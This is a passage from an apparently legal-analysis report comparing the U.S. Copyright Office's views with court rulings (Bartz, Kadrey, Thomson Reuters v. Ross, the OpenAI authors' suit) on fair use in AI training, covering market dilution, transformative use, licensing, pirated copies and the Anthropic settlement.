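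The control group is a poor test of dilution. An AI-written thriller competes with every thriller on sale, including those OpenAI did not train on, so both groups would lose sales and the comparison could miss the loss entirely. Leonard also left out some of the authors' books because they had not sold enough. That may be statistically sensible, but Chhabria thought lesser-known works were the most exposed. Leonard's finding on the sales trend helps OpenAI more, because dilution severe enough to matter should eventually appear in that trend.

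The authors suing OpenAI rely on market-wide evidence and statements by OpenAI employees. The public version of the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) redacts the figure for AI's share of new books. It quotes a finding of a "depressive effect" on sales of human-authored books, a phrase that appears in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. That study's design shows an association but does not establish causation. OpenAI objects that the plaintiffs have no empirical analysis of their own and no evidence that anyone bought an AI-written book instead of one of theirs.

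The employee evidence is less relevant to dilution than it seems. Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing, posted that his "research mission" was to have them write the last two books of *A Song of Ice and Fire* by George R. R. Martin, one of the plaintiffs. A sequel would probably use Martin's characters and setting, which copyright can protect, whereas dilution concerns books that use nothing protected. The authors also say that Gogineni considered the displacement of writers "acceptable economic disruption." This suggests that he expected displacement, but it doesn't show how much has occurred.

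The authors argue that they don't need figures, because *Hachette* allows courts to draw logical inferences about market harm. This argument is stronger in New York than in San Francisco, since Second Circuit decisions bind Stein. He could still distinguish *Hachette* as Chhabria did, because ChatGPT does not provide complete copies of the authors' books.

The second of Chhabria's questions is difficult for these plaintiffs. Many are bestselling novelists, and OpenAI quotes his remark that AI books seem unlikely to take many sales from well-known authors. The best sales data in favor of dilution come from self-published genre fiction, where few readers are looking for Martin or Jonathan Franzen. The first question is also complicated, because the newest models at issue date from 2024 and people may have written many of the later AI books with newer models.

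On the fourth question, the authors' arguments are in tension. They argue under the first factor that OpenAI could have built a working model without their books, so it had no good reason to copy them. But under the fourth factor, they need to show that training on books made the models much better at producing competing books. Both could be true if books matter little for general tasks but a great deal for fiction, and the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* says that better writing in the training data leads to better writing from the model. However, neither side's public brief estimates how many sales the authors would have lost to models trained without copyrighted books.

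## Where the report and the judges differ on learning, licensing and pirated copies

Chhabria agreed with the Copyright Office on market dilution, but Alsup did not. The two judges agreed with each other on lost licensing and rejected the Office's view. All three took different positions on pirated copies.

### Transformative use

Both judges found AI training strongly transformative. Alsup called it "quintessentially transformative," according to the summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use cases. Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's use of the books was highly transformative.

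In Part 3, the U.S. Copyright Office had been more guarded. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but that how transformative depended on what the finished model does and how the developer deploys it. A language model for content moderation has a very different purpose from the books it trained on, but an image model that a developer trains further on an animated series to generate its characters does not. The Office placed many products in between. It considered training a music model on recordings to make more recordings "at best, modestly transformative," because the new recordings satisfy the same desire for entertainment.

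Chhabria wrote that people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, but ask Llama to edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. Several plaintiffs testified that they had used language models, for example to find recipes or get tax advice. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but its commercial motive did not change his conclusion because he thought that commercial purpose matters less when a use is highly transformative.

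The Office and the judges differ less than they appear to. Both judges considered general-purpose text models, which the Office also expected to be transformative in many cases, and neither had to rule on a music generator. Chhabria also saw no indication that Meta had developed Llama to create books that would compete with the plaintiffs'. Evidence of such a purpose could hurt another developer's fair use defense. The posts in which OpenAI's Tarun Gogineni described his work on novel-writing may therefore matter more to the first fair use factor than to market dilution.

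The Office's approach relies heavily on the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision, and Public Knowledge objected to its use of that case. The case fits AI training imperfectly because Warhol's print could replace Goldsmith's photograph in a magazine, while a language model doesn't itself replace a novel, although a novel written with one might. To apply *Warhol* to training, a court has to look beyond the model to what people make with it. The Copyright Alliance goes further than the Office, telling Judge Stein that AI training has no transformative purpose and that *Warhol* significantly undermines the rulings on which OpenAI relies.

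### Human learning

Alsup compared Claude to an aspiring writer who reads many books as inspiration for something new. He considered it unthinkable to charge people each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own writing.

The U.S. Copyright Office had rejected this kind of comparison a month earlier, for two reasons. First, fair use does not excuse everything people do to learn; for example, a student may not copy every book in a library to educate herself. Second, people remember books imperfectly, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.

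The point about the student is the stronger one, because it does not depend on how models work. But it does not settle whether training is fair, since Google copied whole books for its search tool and won. Alsup also accepted part of the point. He thought readers might have to pay to get a book in the first place, but he objected to charging them again for learning from it.

In *Kadrey*, the comparison came from the other side, from law professors supporting the authors. They argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose and had not transformed them. Chhabria disagreed because a model learns by predicting a missing word, checking the answer and adjusting itself, billions or trillions of times. "This is not how a human reads a book," he wrote. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person,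 whereas Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to create new work.

Chhabria agreed with the Office that machines do not learn as people do, but he drew the opposite conclusion about transformative use. He thought the scale of what people can create with Llama made Meta's purpose more valuable under the first factor and the threat to authors more serious under the fourth. Alsup and the professors both thought training resembles reading but disagreed about whether that helped the developer, so the resemblance decides very little by itself.

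### Lost licensing

The U.S. Copyright Office wanted courts to count lost licensing fees against the developer under the fourth fair use factor where licenses for AI training are available or likely to become available. In its view, the factor may favor fair use where developers face insurmountable barriers to licensing some kinds of works, because there is no functioning market to harm.

Meta's experience shows how hard that test could be to apply. According to Chhabria, the company first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Meta found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and that no organization licensed those rights collectively. Only one publisher gave Meta a price. Meta abandoned its efforts after confirming that a shadow library held most of the books it had been trying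 to license. All thirteen plaintiffs said they would have been open to a license, but none had sold one for training a language model or received an offer. A court could conclude that the market did not work or that Meta gave up on it too early.

Chhabria refused to treat unpaid licensing fees as market harm when the use was transformative. Every copyright owner who sues can say that the defendant should have paid for the disputed use, so if the unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case. The court would be assuming that the use required a license, which was the question it had to decide. Alsup accepted that a market for training licenses could develop but wrote that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit."

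Creator groups reply that the licensing market already exists. The Copyright Alliance cites *The New York Times*'s deal with Amazon, Axel Springer's with OpenAI, Getty Images' with Perplexity, and several between record companies and AI developers. The Association of American Publishers had told the Office that treating unauthorized training as fair use would make authors and publishers subsidize AI development. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, however, had warned that a licensing requirement would limit competition to companies that own large collections or can afford to license them.

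The judges objected to counting the lost fees at all, so more licensing deals would not answer them. The Copyright Alliance has a better argument in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which it also cites and which, like *Hachette*, binds Stein. Scientists at Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their files, and the Second Circuit counted the lost licensing fees because publishers had a workable way to sell permission. The court limited this to "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets," partly to avoid the circularity that troubled Chhabria. But it did not consider the photocopying transformative, and Chhabria's rule covers only transformative uses. The dispute over licensing therefore depends partly on the first factor. A judge who found a music generator only modestly transformative, as the Office would, could count the fees without contradicting Chhabria.

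Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees, but he noted that a developer who loses on fair use will often have to buy a license rather than stop what it is doing.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The case involved Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and ROSS Intelligence, a startup that wanted to build a competing search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages of varying relevance, and based many of the questions on these headnotes.

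In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the court upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and said that ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026) quotes the court's reply that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use." *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court looked at the purpose of the training and found the use "minimally transformative, at best." The court also distinguished *Sega*, where copying had been necessary to reach the functional parts of the code.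 ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million freely available opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The authors suing OpenAI can cite that sentence, since they argue that the company could have built a working model without their books.

Thomson Reuters claimed two kinds of market harm, one to Westlaw subscriptions and the other to an emerging market for licensing AI training data (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*). The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted the effect on "a potential market for AI training data," as Matthew Sag discusses in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) presents the appeal as a victory for that theory,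 meaning that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

There is little evidence for that reading. Montgomery-Reeves did not mention licensing markets, dilution or the Copyright Office when she stated the court's holding. According to Brinsa, Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The Copyright Alliance had good reason to use a favorable ruling on licensing, but it cites the decision in its brief's section on transformative purpose, not the one on licensing markets.

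The decision may matter more for dilution, even though the court did not need that theory. ROSS's customers saw only passages from public court opinions, which nobody owns, yet the court counted the business that Westlaw stood to lose. That fits poorly with the view of critics who think only infringing outputs can cause market harm, and with the Department of Justice's argument that courts should judge training separately from what comes later. But ROSS's makers designed it to replace one product, Westlaw, while a novelist whose readers drift toward thousands of AI-written books faces less direct competition.

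The court also stressed that ROSS's system generated no text of its own, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling does not bind courts in New York or California. It should be most useful against developers who train on one kind of work to sell a product with the same function, such as a news summarizer trained on news, and least useful against developers of general-purpose chatbots. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance nonetheless thinks it should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

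### Pirated copies

The U.S. Copyright Office thought that knowingly training on pirated works should weigh against fair use without deciding the matter.

Alsup was stricter. He judged Anthropic's library separately from its training and found that all four factors weighed against the pirated copies in it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, he held that Anthropic had no right to keep the books indefinitely "on the chance that some might prove useful," even though it later trained on some of them and bought copies of others. He reasoned that the market for books would collapse if the law let people take any book they could have bought because they might later put it to a transformative use. In dicta, he also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training and immediately discarded it.

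Meta's conduct came close to that hypothetical. It downloaded the shadow library LibGen in October 2022 to test whether books would improve Llama, intending to buy licenses if they did. In spring 2023, after employees took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, it decided to train on the pirated files instead. It eventually downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

Chhabria judged the downloading by its purpose, which was to train Llama. He considered the downloading transformative because the training was. He wrote that calling it piracy and stopping there "begs the question," since whether the copying was unlawful depends on whether it was fair use. He cited a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation on this point. But he rejected Meta's claim that the source was irrelevant. Downloading from a shadow library could count against a developer if it helped the library supply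 pirated books to other people, but the authors had no evidence of that.

Chhabria was less sure whether bad faith matters. The Supreme Court has doubted that it belongs in fair use analysis, while an older Ninth Circuit decision requires defendants to act in good faith. Chhabria thought it should matter little, because a developer's motives don't make its product more likely to replace a book. The Third Circuit also left the question open in *Ross*. Brinsa reports, though, that to whatever extent good faith still matters, the court counted it against ROSS that the company had tried to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials.

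Anthropic kept a permanent library for general use, whereas Meta put the books into training datasets. But the judges do disagree, because under the reasoning in Alsup's dicta, Meta's downloading would also be infringing. Under Chhabria's approach, a developer whose training is fair has little reason under copyright law to buy the books first, while Alsup's approach preserves the sale of at least one copy. One sale earns an author little, but the sales would add up if every developer had to buy a copy.

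Public Knowledge and Lee have objected to counting the use of pirated sources against developers. The Copyright Alliance wants courts to give that use more weight than the Office did, and told Stein that knowingly using pirated works should weigh "heavily" against fair use.

### The *Bartz* settlement

Alsup's ruling on the library left Anthropic facing a trial over damages, and in July 2025 he allowed the three writers to represent a class of copyright owners. US law permits awards of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The eventual settlement covered roughly 480,000 books, so the theoretical maximum award was more than $70 billion.

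Under the settlement announced in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the shadow libraries. The copyright owners gave up only claims over past conduct and kept any claims about Claude's outputs. Alsup gave preliminary approval that month, and Mills reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026.

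Mills also misleadingly calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, so the authors' remaining claims concerned the pirated library. A developer that bought and scanned its books, as Anthropic later did, would owe nothing under his ruling. The settlement sets no precedent and ended the case before an appeals court could review his rulings on training or on the pirated library.

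### The four issues compared

| Issue | Part 3 | *Bartz* (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | Often transformative, to a degree that depends on the product | "Quintessentially transformative" | Highly transformative |
| Human learning | Rejects the comparison | Relies on the comparison | Rejects the comparison but still finds training transformative |
| Lost licensing | Counts where licenses are available or feasible | Does not count | Does not count for a transformative use, because the reasoning would be circular |
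| Pirated copies | Knowing use weighs against fair use but does not decide it | Permanent library unlawful; doubts that any such downloading is excusable | Downloading shares the purpose of the training |
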